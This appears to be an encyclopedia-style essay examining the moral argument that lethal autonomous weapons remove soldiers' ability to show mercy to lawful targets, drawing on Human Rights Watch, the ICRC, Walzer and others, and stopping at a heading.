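# The argument from mercy and compassion against lethal autonomous weapons

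## What the argument claims and where it came from

The argument from mercy is a moral objection to lethal autonomous weapons. Soldiers sometimes have an enemy in their sights, know that the law allows them to shoot, and hold fire anyway. Proponents argue that a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself cannot do this, so states should ban such weapons or keep them under human control. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, brought the argument to a wide public. The report combined several different claims, and any one of them could be wrong without the others being wrong.

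### The weapon and the law

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. There is near agreement on this definition. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, took it from usage that the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch already shared, and ICRC (2026), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross, uses nearly the same words. The weapon's sensors compare what they detect with a "target profile", a general description built from signs such as heat or shape, and the weapon strikes if the two match. The user therefore does not know in advance whom or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where. This matters most for an argument about mercy, because nobody can decide to spare a particular person without knowing that the person is there. A human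 supervisor changes little if they have no time to act, and Heyns counted a weapon as autonomous when a human could override it only in theory.

Some weapons that fit the definition are decades old. ICRC (2021) listed systems on warships that shoot down incoming missiles, similar systems on tanks, and loitering munitions that hunt for radars. The mercy argument is about weapons that attack people, and the ICRC knew of none in use against people except landmines. That may have begun to change. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites activists who say that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely.

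International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, gives soldiers wide permission to kill other soldiers. In the 2023 article *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, writes that a combatant is open to attack anywhere and at any time unless he is hors de combat, which means out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or unconsciousness. Soldiers may attack a combatant even when he is asleep or threatens nobody at that moment. They may not target civilians, except those who take a direct part in the fighting, and only while they do so. An attack that kills civilian bystanders may still be lawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

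International humanitarian law allows a soldier to shoot a lawful target but does not oblige him to, though his orders might. The law therefore allows mercy, the decision to spare such a target. Compassion is the feeling of concern for another person that may lead him to show mercy.

### Three claims about emotion

Supporters of autonomous weapons had argued that a machine feels no fear or rage and so will not lash out at civilians. Human Rights Watch granted that the point had some merit but replied that such a machine also feels no compassion. Its report then makes three claims over about a page.

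One version of the argument uses the example of a child who points a gun at a robot. Shooting the child might be lawful, but a human soldier might think of his or her own children, hold fire, and try to capture the child or advance from another direction. This is mercy in the strict sense, because the soldier knowingly gives up something the law allows. Philosophers usually discuss the same choice through Michael Walzer's "naked soldier", an enemy who is a lawful target but visibly harmless at that moment, such as a man taking a bath. The child is a harder case, since a soldier who spares someone with a raised gun risks being killed.

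A separate claim is that compassion restrains soldiers from killing civilians. The law already forbids killing them deliberately, and compassion helps soldiers obey it. Human Rights Watch added that empathy helps soldiers recognise who is a civilian. In its example, a frightened mother runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. The soldier recognises her fear and the children's game, but a machine might register one person charging and two people armed. The report drew on the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who argue that a system with no emotional states of its own cannot use them to predict anyone else's. Even if they are right about machines, the point has little to do with mercy, because nobody in the scene is a lawful target and the soldier who holds fire has only understood the situation correctly.

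The report blurred these two claims. It concluded from the case of the armed child that armies would find it harder to limit civilian casualties. But the point of the example is that killing the child would be legal, because the child, though quite possibly a civilian, has lost the law's protection by joining the fight.

The remaining claim is about tyranny. Human Rights Watch wrote that even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and that a ruler with robots would not have this worry. Its *Shaking the Foundations* repeated the point in 2014 in the context of protests and policing, and Heyns cited the remark that robots do not stage coups. Soldiers who refuse to shoot into a peaceful crowd are refusing an unlawful order, so they too are sparing people they have no right to kill. Their refusal protects a political check on rulers, who need the cooperation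 of armed men. Compassion is only one reason those men might refuse, and unpaid wages might be another.

Suppose engineers built a weapon that never broke the law. It could not fire on a peaceful crowd, and most of the worry about civilians would go away. Some would remain, because a commander may call off a lawful strike to save bystanders, and Human Rights Watch did mention mercy as something needed beyond the legal test. But the weapon could still lawfully kill the child with the gun. Critics who reply only that machines will one day follow the law more faithfully than soldiers therefore haven't answered the argument about mercy towards lawful targets.

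### How the claim changed after 2012

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, gave the most careful early version of the claim. He also acknowledged that robots would not act out of revenge, panic or spite, that they do not rape, and that they could wait to be shot at before shooting. In some settings, he wrote, they might follow the law better than people do.

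Heyns objected to the standard supporters proposed, which was to accept a machine if it did no worse than the law requires of soldiers. The law sets only a minimum, and soldiers' actual conduct falls on both sides of it. Some murder prisoners, while others show what Heyns called "some measure of grace and compassion". A machine built to the minimum would eliminate both kinds of conduct. He warned that relying on entities that cannot rise above the minimum might mean "giving up on hope for a better world". That warning is stronger than the reasoning behind it, since whether the exchange is a bad one depends on how much conduct lies above the minimum and how much below. But he was right that a test based only on whether a weapon breaks the law cannot detect the loss of conduct better than the law requires. Heyns asked for less than Human Rights Watch had. He wanted national moratoria until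 states agreed on an international framework, with the burden of proof on those who wished to use the weapons.

The Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, then took up compassion in its General Comment 36, on the right to life. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) quotes the passage, in which the Committee says that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. It says states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life. The Committee thus treated the lack of compassion as a reason for doubt, but made conformity with the right to life the test.

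The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stated the mercy claim most exactly. It wrote in 2021 that taking human agency out of decisions about life and death removes the possibility of restraint, by which it meant that "people may decide not to use force even if it would be lawful". The ICRC did not mention civilians in that sentence or suggest that the machine would break a rule. The sentence is part of a longer passage on agency, responsibility and dignity. The ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, a ban on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and limits on the rest. It also gave a separate reason for the ban on targeting people, that a target profile cannot reliably pick out a fighter who is surrendering or badly wounded, so a reader could reject the point about restraint and still accept that recommendation.

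By 2025 compassion had become a supporting consideration for Human Rights Watch as well. The group now cited it mainly as an aid to the proportionate use of force, especially by police, alongside newer objections about discrimination, privacy and dignity. Bonnie Docherty, who works on the issue for the group, still made the older point when she spoke about the report. Common Dreams quoted her as saying that autonomous weapons lack "emotions like compassion that can generate restraint to violence".

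### Compassion in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Mercy has had at most a small part in the most recent round. ABC News' account of the session that ended on 21 November 2026 covers human control, accountability and whether new rules should be binding, but does not mention mercy or compassion. This is partly because states there have approached the subject mainly through international humanitarian law, as Human Rights Watch observes, and an objection to killings which that law allows is awkward to raise there. The mercy argument enters indirectly, as one of several reasons for a demand that others support on other grounds. The treaty that Human Rights Watch wants would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that operate without "meaningful human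 control", but its proposed terms do not mention compassion. States dispute what meaningful human control requires, but the part that matters for the mercy argument is a person's ability to intervene in the particular decision to attack.

As of December 2026 there is no treaty and no agreement to negotiate one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Brazil and six other countries proposed to start them, and 98 states supported binding rules at the conference's midpoint, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Activists also blamed the United States. The parties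 settled for a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding.

### A legal argument and a moral one

Some writers make the bolder claim that the law itself requires compassion. The philosopher Peter Asaro has written that international humanitarian law explicitly requires combatants to apply "compassion and judgement", and Guarini and Bello hold that "the laws of war require compassion". If they were right, a weapon incapable of compassion could not meet a legal duty, and there would be no need to argue about the moral worth of sparing an enemy.

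Heller rejects this. He argues that deliberately killing civilians is always unlawful, whatever the killer feels, so a duty of compassion could affect only the killing of combatants. But no treaty or rule of customary law requires a soldier to spare a combatant who is otherwise a lawful target. The law defines who is hors de combat, and all other enemy combatants remain open to attack. A soldier who lets one of them go has made an ethical decision.

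That seems right, and the most likely ways around it are weak. One is to invoke the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision that appeals to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Heyns cited it when he reported a different argument of Asaro's, that the law implicitly requires a human to make the decision to kill. Even if it does, that rule is about who decides, and a soldier who looks at the enemy, thinks it over and fires has satisfied it.

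Human rights law supports the argument no better. Human Rights Watch conceded in 2014 that this law does not require compassion as such. In a 2025 report it said the same of the right to life, although elsewhere in the report it called compassion and judgment "necessary to uphold" that right. In policing, the lack of an explicit requirement matters little, because officers may kill only as a last resort and must exercise restraint, so compassion helps them do what the law already asks. In war, the right to life forbids "arbitrary" killing, and a killing counts as arbitrary when it breaks international humanitarian law, so the right depends on the same rules that permit a soldier to shoot.

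The moral version needs no such duty. It accepts that the soldier may lawfully fire and says that something of value is lost when nobody is in a position to hold back. Put together from Human Rights Watch, Heyns and the Red Cross, it runs as follows:

1. Mercy has value. When a soldier spares a lawful target, that is at least sometimes a good thing to do, even though the law does not require it.
2. Soldiers show mercy often enough to matter. If hardly anyone ever held fire, removing the possibility would cost little, and soldiers also commit atrocities that a machine without rage might not.
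3. An autonomous weapon cannot show mercy. Once activated, it attacks what fits its target profile, and no person decides about the particular human being in front of it.
4. States should therefore ban such weapons, or keep them under human control so that someone can still decide not to fire. This step also assumes that the loss of mercy outweighs whatever good the weapons would do, including any lives that they would save.

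## Whether sparing a lawful target is good

Most of the examples in this debate come from a few pages of Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*. Walzer collected five accounts by soldiers who had an enemy at their mercy and were reluctant to shoot. One was George Orwell, a sniper on the republican side in the Spanish Civil War. He saw a man jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but this was plainly a fellow human being, and he did not feel like shooting him. (He also admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed.)

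Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, had moved by night to a spot overlooking the Austrian trenches. In the morning he took aim at a young officer. The officer lit a cigarette, and Lussu wanted one too. He believed the war was necessary and knew it was his duty to fire. But leading a hundred men against another hundred seemed to him different from picking out one man who had no idea of the danger, and he thought killing him like that would be murder. He asked his corporal whether he would shoot, and the corporal refused as well.

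At Anzio, in the Second World War, the British soldier Raleigh Trevelyan and his men saw a German wander across their line of fire at sunrise, apparently enjoying the spring morning as they had been. One of the men asked whether to shoot the German, and Trevelyan said to scare him away instead.

Walzer thought these refusals were central to the rules of war. On his account, an enemy cuts himself off from me when he tries to kill me, but only temporarily, and something as ordinary as smoking a cigarette can restore the connection. Even so, Walzer held that soldiers may kill such men, because soldiers train to fight, carry weapons and fight on command, and even a conscript has let others make him into a dangerous man. He therefore called the refusals acts of kindness, "more passionate than principled". He also noted that Orwell wrote that you don't feel like shooting, which is a weaker claim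 than that you shouldn't. The stories show that decent men felt this reluctance, but not whether they were right to act on it.

### Mercy beyond duty

Walzer likened the refusals to supererogatory acts, which are morally good but go beyond what duty requires. Renic (2019) develops this comparison in *Battlefield Mercy* and finds a difficulty in it. Someone who gives a large sum to a stranger usually breaks no duty, but a soldier who holds fire may. American military law allows the death penalty for a soldier who "willfully fails to do his utmost" to engage enemy troops. Some philosophers hold that an act cannot be supererogatory if it requires neglecting an obligation.

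Renic answers with an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A woman on her way to a lunch appointment comes across a car crash and offers one of her kidneys to the victim. She misses the lunch, but her generosity still goes beyond what duty required. So breaking a duty can be justified if it does enough good. Fighting the enemy is a much weightier duty than keeping a lunch appointment, though, since other people's lives may depend on it. Renic concludes that mercy in battle earns praise only when the target poses no immediate physical threat. Even then, sparing an enemy who is hors de combat is simply a duty, and sparing one who is about to kill someone is wrong.

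During the 1991 Gulf War, Western forces bombarded retreating Iraqi troops for ten hours on what became known as the Highway of Death, killing 400 of them, by Renic's figures, without losing anyone. Most observers accepted that the attack was lawful, but it troubled many of them. Elsewhere in the war, British helicopter pilots circled over Iraqi tanks to warn the crews to get out before the pilots destroyed the tanks. One pilot said that they had total superiority and didn't use it. Renic compares this to mercy in a criminal court, which can soften a sentence when the rules make it harsher than justice requires. The rule that exposes every combatant to attack at all times is similarly blunt, and mercy can correct it.

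The contrast makes mercy look slightly better than it should, because the pilots gave up very little by showing it. They still destroyed the tanks, whereas sparing the column on the highway would have meant letting the troops themselves escape.

Renic's condition also conflicts with Human Rights Watch's main example, a child pointing a gun. The child is an immediate threat, so under the condition a soldier who holds fire does wrong. Renic himself does not apply the condition consistently. He says mercy would have been supererogatory in the case of an American marine in Afghanistan who shot a boy of about thirteen while the boy was firing an assault rifle at the marine's unit. Perhaps the condition needs to depend on whom mercy puts at risk. A soldier who risks only his own life to spare a child does something admirable, but it is much less clear that he may risk the lives of the men beside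 him.

### Lives saved and lives put at risk

On the simplest account, losing mercy means that people die whom someone would have spared. Heyns (2017), developing his work for the UN, wrote that force in war now has to pass two thresholds, because it must be lawful and a human being must also think it necessary and warranted in the particular case. A soldier who thinks "It's lawful, but it's awful" stops at the second threshold. Autonomous weapons would remove this check, at least if their makers set them to use all the force that the law allows. Heyns gave the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who met a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, a high decoration, but he escorted it to safety.

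Anyone who counts the lives saved by mercy also has to count the lives lost because of it. At Anzio, Trevelyan's men laughed about the German they had scared off, except for a Sergeant Chesteron. He said they should have killed the man, because his friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were.

Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, gives a larger-scale case. Near the end of the American Civil War, the Union general Ulysses Grant saw Confederate troops escaping across a bridge as their army left Richmond. He wrote that he "had not the heart" to turn his artillery on them, and that he hoped to capture them soon. Over the following week, the same troops fought his men in some of the most desperate fighting of the war. Grant worried throughout that they would get away and become a guerrilla force, and Zając partly credits luck that they did not.

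Grant at least knew the wider military situation and had the authority to expose his men to extra danger, whereas a private has neither that knowledge nor that authority. Zając infers that when low-ranking soldiers on the just side of a war spare lawful targets, they do more harm than good on average. One general's decision is weak support for so broad a claim. Zając has no data on what spared soldiers went on to do, and Walzer's ordinary soldier, who hides, is frightened and prays for a minor wound, may not have done very much. But Zając is right that mercy creates risk and that the merciful soldier rarely bears all of it. Much of it falls on comrades who had no say.

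Heller adds that an army stays effective only if mercy is rare. If enough soldiers refused to shoot, their side would lose, which would be good if it were the aggressor but disastrous if it were defending itself. This does not show that any particular act of mercy is bad, since nobody proposes that soldiers should always hold fire. But it is awkward for the argument's defenders, because the rarer mercy is, the less is lost when machines replace soldiers.

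One way out would be for both sides to show mercy, so that neither gains by it. Armies have tried this. Francis Lieber's code for the Union army in the American Civil War forbade soldiers to fire on sentries except to drive them back to their own lines. But according to Walzer, such limits have never lasted, because they favour the larger and better-equipped army. The weaker side depends on ambush and surprise and refuses to give them up.

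### The freedom not to shoot

Another of Walzer's five soldiers, the writer Robert Graves, was looking through his telescopic sights when he saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. Graves's reluctance saved nobody, so it was worthless if mercy matters only because of the lives it saves.

Leveringhaus (2016), in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, finds the value in the attacker's freedom instead. He sees autonomous weapons as carrying out decisions that their programmers have made. He argues that they lack the ability to do otherwise, for example by putting the gun down out of pity for the person in front of it. He thinks that people must keep this freedom at the point where force is used if they are to keep their humanity in war. Graves and his sergeant both had this freedom, which a machine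 in their place would lack. On this view, it is worth having even when a soldier uses it to shoot.

This avoids part of Chesteron's complaint, since it doesn't imply that any given act of mercy was wise. Leveringhaus accepts that pity might be misplaced towards a genocidal militia on its way to a massacre. But a soldier who is free to spare a lawful target is also free to murder a prisoner. Someone who values the freedom for its own sake has to explain why it is worth the crimes soldiers commit with it.

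Readers disagree about what kind of argument this is. Zając treats it as an argument about consequences, namely that machines that never refuse an order would remove one obstacle to unjust wars. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, read it as a form of threshold deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results, unless the stakes are very high. Their reading fits better with what Leveringhaus says about keeping our humanity. It also makes the argument harder to refute, because evidence that autonomous weapons would save some lives on balance would not defeat it, though evidence that they would save a great many might.

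### An outcome left open

The international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can follow the law at least as well as soldiers do. They see some merit in arguments from compassion but prefer not to rely on them, because soldiers also feel anger and cruelty. Instead, they emphasize a person's freedom to choose. As long as a person decides, he may hold fire out of pity, on principle or on a whim, so neither he nor his target has to regard the outcome as settled. Shany and Shereshevsky connect this to dignity through the philosopher Joseph Raz, who described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. On a battlefield run by machines, they say, both sides would be caught up in a chain of events that somebody had fixed in advance.

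Supporters of the argument point out that the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never commands them to. An army of autonomous weapons might turn that permission into a policy of attacking every lawful target. They are right about the law, but it gives their argument less support than it needs. The law leaves the choice to commanders as well as to individual soldiers, and a commander still makes that choice when deciding whether to launch an autonomous weapon. Soldiers may also have less choice than supporters suggest, because they can be punished for failing to fight.

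An autonomous weapon removes the chance that a person will relent, though the target may still survive if he finds cover or the weapon misses. While he is a lawful target, that chance can only help him, because the law already lets the attacker kill him. Once he surrenders, however, the law protects him, and he has every reason to prefer an attacker that cannot break it.

Shany and Shereshevsky value choice, but they allow that a weapon which greatly reduced suffering might be acceptable without it. They also allow that a machine programmed to hold back would weaken their case.

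Heyns had already considered the target's side, writing that people facing a machine have no avenue, "futile or not", of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He conceded that such appeals often have no real chance in modern war. But he thought that human beings need hope, and that giving machines the power of life and death would make the world bleaker even for people whom no machine ever attacked. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher had asked in 2016 whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the commander of the aircraft could in principle be merciful, if hoping for mercy is just as futile.

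Birnbacher is right about bombers, because people on the ground cannot plead with someone thousands of feet above them. At close range, though, an appeal sometimes works. Renic retells a story by the German writer Ernst Jünger, who was about to kill an enemy soldier in the First World War when the man held out a photograph of himself with his family, and Jünger could not go through with it. So the loss of hope is a reason to prefer an infantryman to an autonomous weapon, but hardly a reason to prefer a bomber. It also does little to explain Walzer's stories, because Lussu's officer and the German at Anzio did not know that anyone was aiming at them and so were not hoping for mercy.

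### The justice of the war

Walzer holds that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill, whichever side's cause is just. Other philosophers, usually called revisionists, think that a soldier who fights for an unjust cause has no right to kill those who resist him. If they are correct, a soldier on the unjust side who holds fire is only refraining from a wrong, as Renic points out. Stigler, who was flying for Nazi Germany, would have done no more than he owed the bomber's crew, though it still took courage. On this view, Trevelyan's men at Anzio, who were on the just side, accepted a risk to themselves for the sake of a man who had no right to be fighting them.

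That man may have had little choice about being there. Zając agrees that soldiers have a reason to spare conscripts, and a stronger one the more the conscripts were coerced. But he argues that coercion may excuse fighting in an unjust war but very rarely justifies it, and that the soldiers who would bear the extra risk are innocent too. In his view, mercy made most sense in wars like the First World War, where neither side had a just cause and conscripts did much of the fighting. If soldiers there spared enemies who posed no immediate threat, the habit could grow into an unspoken local truce and save lives on both sides.

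Child soldiers are a harder case for him, as are adults whose commanders threaten to kill them and their families. These people are wholly innocent, even if they fight for an unjust side. Zając describes an incident in which Paul Scharre's small unit was watching a village that was a centre of Taliban activity, and the Taliban used a child of about six as a lookout. Letting the child go meant failing the mission and risking an attack by a much larger force, but the soldiers never seriously considered killing the child. Unlike the child in Human Rights Watch's example, this one was not pointing a gun at anybody, so sparing the child meets Renic's condition.

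Autonomous weapons would change this calculation, partly in a way that supports using them. Chesteron objected to mercy because it endangered the men in his trench. If machines do the fighting at the front, there are fewer comrades to endanger, and the side that uses them can take the risk of trying to capture a child instead of shooting. Zając goes further and predicts that armies would stop using conscripts and child soldiers because such weapons would make them militarily useless, just as the machine gun ended cavalry charges. The machine gun is a poor precedent, because armies went on sending conscripted infantry against it throughout the First World War.

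### Mercy and dignity

Zając discusses mercy as part of a wider review of the claim that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, by which he means the inherent worth of every person. Birnbacher had rejected that claim, but he considered only civilians because he saw soldiers as "part of the game". Zając replies that soldiers can be wronged in war too, for instance when the enemy kills them by treachery, and he reconsiders the arguments with soldiers in mind.

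Zając argues that most dignity-based arguments against autonomous weapons either fail or reduce to another kind of argument. He thinks the complaint that a machine kills arbitrarily is really a complaint that it would break the law, since a process that reliably follows the law is not arbitrary. The complaint that it treats people as objects misdescribes combat, in which human soldiers also respond to their enemies as threats. And if nobody could rightly kill without fully appreciating the value of the life he was taking, very few soldiers in history would have fought rightly, even in a good cause. Zając finds that mercy is the only dignity-based argument that is valid and does not reduce to another kind. On this argument, the enemy would lose the chance of mercy even if the weapon obeyed the law perfectly.

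He nevertheless thinks it far too weak to justify a ban. He doubts that sparing lawful targets does good overall when the just side does it, and he expects child and slave soldiers to be too few to change the overall result. He weighs these losses against the civilians whom more precise weapons might save and the soldiers who would no longer have to fight at the front. Some supporters of a ban also prefer other arguments. Sharkey (2018) wants autonomous weapons prohibited but calls the risk to dignity only one of many reasons, and not the most compelling.

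The idea that mercy is supererogatory raises a further difficulty. If sparing an enemy goes beyond duty, he has no right to it, and a machine that lawfully kills a man in his bath takes away nothing he could have claimed. States can still protect things to which nobody has a right, but they then have to weigh them against other goods, including lives. Zając does this weighing without knowing how many enemies soldiers actually spare or how many people the new weapons would save.

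## How often soldiers hold fire, and how often they do worse

No one has counted how often soldiers spare lawful targets. A count would be hard to make because holding fire can be an offence, which gives soldiers reason to keep quiet about it. Writers on killing in war have instead relied on the share of soldiers who fire their weapons in battle at all.

### Firing rates

The best-known figure comes from S. L. A. Marshall, an American journalist and reserve officer. In his 1947 book *Men Against Fire*, he claimed that fewer than 25% of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in battle. He tried to gather enlisted men soon after a fight and ask them as a group what had happened. On Makin Island in the Pacific, he spoke to the survivors of a Japanese night attack the day after it, but he couldn't talk to the troops in Normandy until several weeks after the landings.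 He used the same method in Korea and concluded that more than half of the infantrymen there were firing.

Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, published the recollections of Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall in Korea in 1953. Brennan remembered Marshall asking about half a dozen soldiers in a bunker where they had been and what they had seen. Marshall wrote down very little, and the question of who had fired came up only incidentally. Brennan asked him whether the percentages in his book were supportable, but decades later was not sure he had ever got a definite answer. An army captain who accompanied Marshall in Europe could not recall him asking about firing at all. Marshall claimed to have filled some 800 notebooks, but researchers have found only a few, and his papers contain no statistical analysis. Chambers concluded that Marshall's figure was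 probably a guess, and that he wanted a dramatic number to support his argument.

The historian Robert Engen had better material in the long questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in about their battle experience after coming out of the line in Italy and north-west Europe in 1944 and 1945, which then sat unanalysed in an Ottawa archive, according to History News Network's *Historian analyzes Second World War surveys*. Engen (2012), in *Killing for their Country*, wrote that Marshall's claim "can be verifiably disproven". He also found little support in biology, psychology or military history for the idea that people have an innate resistance to killing. Human Rights Watch has appealed to such a resistance, and Heller, who argues against the group, grants it too.

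Heller cites a figure that about 90% of soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy. He takes this as evidence that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill when the law allows it, but shooting at the enemy is not the same as killing. The figure is consistent with a survey of veterans of the 1st Cavalry Division, published in 2000 as *Reading Athena's Dance Card*, in which only nine said they had never fired, according to HistoryNet.

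None of these numbers measures mercy, because a soldier may also hold fire because he is frightened, sees nobody or has no order to shoot. Brennan's own carbine jammed the first time he tried to use it. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin repeats a version of Marshall's claim in which only 15% of men fired, and he treats it as a human failing, a lack of "offensive spirit". A high firing rate is also weak evidence against mercy. A survey would probably have counted Orwell as a soldier who fired, even though he spared one man.

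Some indirect evidence suggests that armies take compassion seriously. In *Battlefield Mercy*, Renic quotes a British brigadier of the First World War, F. P. Crozier, who complained that the British soldier "is a kindly fellow" and that training had to corrode this mentality. Marshall's claims later helped persuade the US Army to train its infantry to fire more. Officers would be unlikely to work so hard against an impulse they never saw in their soldiers, though Marshall's readers may have been trying to overcome fear rather than kindness. Heller is probably right that soldiers seldom spare a lawful target, but we cannot tell from the firing rates whether they do so once in fifty encounters or once in five thousand.

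### Soldiers at their worst

Arkin expects autonomous weapons to make mistakes but thinks they could still behave better than soldiers do. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It feels no anger over a dead comrade. It could carry better sensors and combine information from many sources faster than a person could. Arkin also thinks a robot could avoid the human habit of forcing new information to fit existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving beside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some of them.

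Experiments support the claim about fear. Heller describes one in which researchers made police officers anxious and had them decide whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. The officers' error rate almost doubled, to nearly 20%, implying that they shot about one in five of the surrendering suspects. In battle, the same error would kill people who are hors de combat.

For evidence of how soldiers behave in a real war, Arkin relied on a survey that the US Army carried out in Iraq between August and October 2006. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that a team of army mental health experts questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, held focus groups, and asked about ethics for the first time. About 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants, defined as damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Those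 with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% overall thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. More than a third accepted torture in some circumstances. David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, responded with a letter telling his troops that "adherence to our values distinguishes us from our enemy" (U.S. Army, *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*).

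Published accounts of the survey differ. Arkin writes that 45% of soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, which would leave 55% who did. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives the share willing to report as 44%. On either figure, about half the soldiers did not say they would report a comrade for such an act.

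Still, the survey supports Arkin less than it seems to. The soldiers admitted to damaging property and hitting people, not to killing, and the published findings do not cover how often they had held back. The link between anger and misconduct fits his argument, but hard fighting could cause both. Warner and colleagues found that the amount and intensity of combat predicted unethical behaviour better than anything else they measured.

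Training can also improve soldiers' conduct. After a second survey in 2007 found much the same problems, one American division in Iraq began a course in which officers and sergeants spent 60 to 90 minutes with their own soldiers discussing film clips, including the village scenes in *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the course with 421 after it. The share who reported destroying property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. There was no untrained group for comparison, and some soldiers may only have learned which answers were expected. Still, anyone who compares future machines with soldiers should use well-trained soldiers as the standard.

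Deliberate killing of civilians is much worse than anything in the survey. Arkin cites a study of Vietnam in which every man in heavy combat, and a third of those in moderate combat, had seen atrocities or taken some part in murdering non-combatants. The figures don't separate witnesses from participants. Heller, using figures from the Early Warning Project, counts 20 places where armed groups were intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. He infers that compassion fails far more often than it succeeds.

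Machines would not necessarily have prevented those deaths. Some massacres begin with rage, and a machine would not start those. In others, leaders choose to kill civilians to terrorise a population or to remove future fighters. Arkin lists these motives and says that they are alien to artificial intelligence, but a weapon without them could still carry out a massacre if the person who sets its targets has them.

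### Mistakes and distance

Much of the civilian death toll in recent American wars comes from misidentification rather than cruelty. Heller cites Gregory McNeal, who attributed 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to misidentification, and Larry Lewis, who attributed 50% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan to it. When American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, they took an arch on the building as confirmation that it was a Taliban base, although arches are common in the region. Compassion for civilians can't stop a soldier from shooting someone he doesn't know is a civilian. Mercy towards enemies might occasionally save a civilian, since a soldier who spares someone he takes for a harmless insurgent may be sparing a farmer. But it can't save many civilians if soldiers rarely spare anyone.

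In an early reply to Human Rights Watch, *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans* (2012), Benjamin Wittes argued that a complete ban would oblige armies to go on making human mistakes of this kind even where machines made fewer. He wanted states to use machines where they protected civilians better than humans did, and not elsewhere. His examples were an underwater weapon that hunts military submarines, a missile defence system that works faster without human approval, and a robot that shoots uniformed soldiers as they approach American positions in a war between states.

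The submarine and the missile are good examples for Wittes partly because the question of mercy rarely arises there. A torpedo crew cannot see whether anyone inside a submarine is frightened. The robot facing infantry is different, because a human sentry might notice that one of the approaching soldiers is lost or very young. Wittes supported the idea with a video of a factory robot that sorted coloured pills into bottles without error. Uniforms might be nearly as easy to tell apart as pills, but a soldier may be trying to surrender.

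Heller extends the point about submarines to most of modern war. Compassion is irrelevant to someone who drops bombs from 25,000 feet or fires a rocket at a target 50 miles away, and he thinks it hardly matters to a drone operator who sees people as moving smudges on a screen. Autonomous weapons would therefore remove little mercy from war if they replaced rockets and bombers, and the most if they replaced infantry.

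Heller seems to be wrong about what drone crews feel. Renic argues that the video feed brings operators close to the people they kill, even from thousands of miles away. Brandon Bryant, who operated American Predator drones, described waiting for a group of men to go to bed and then killing them in their sleep, which he called "cowardly murder". A British operator destroyed a truck and then watched two suspected fighters come back to look at it. He felt sorry for them, because his own father used to take him out in trucks. When they heard the next missile coming, one threw himself on top of the other, and the operator believed he had killed a father and son. In a survey of 141 intelligence analysts and officers who worked on remote combat, three-quarters reported emotions such as grief, remorse and sadness.

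Yet nobody in Renic's drone stories spared the target. He explains that once commanders have authorised a strike, they and any soldiers on the ground whom the target may endanger expect the crew to fire. He also admits that nobody knows how much of the distress comes from a wish to show mercy. So the drone evidence shows that people can still feel compassion from a distance, but it gives no reason to think that drone crews often act on it.

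### What feeling does for the law

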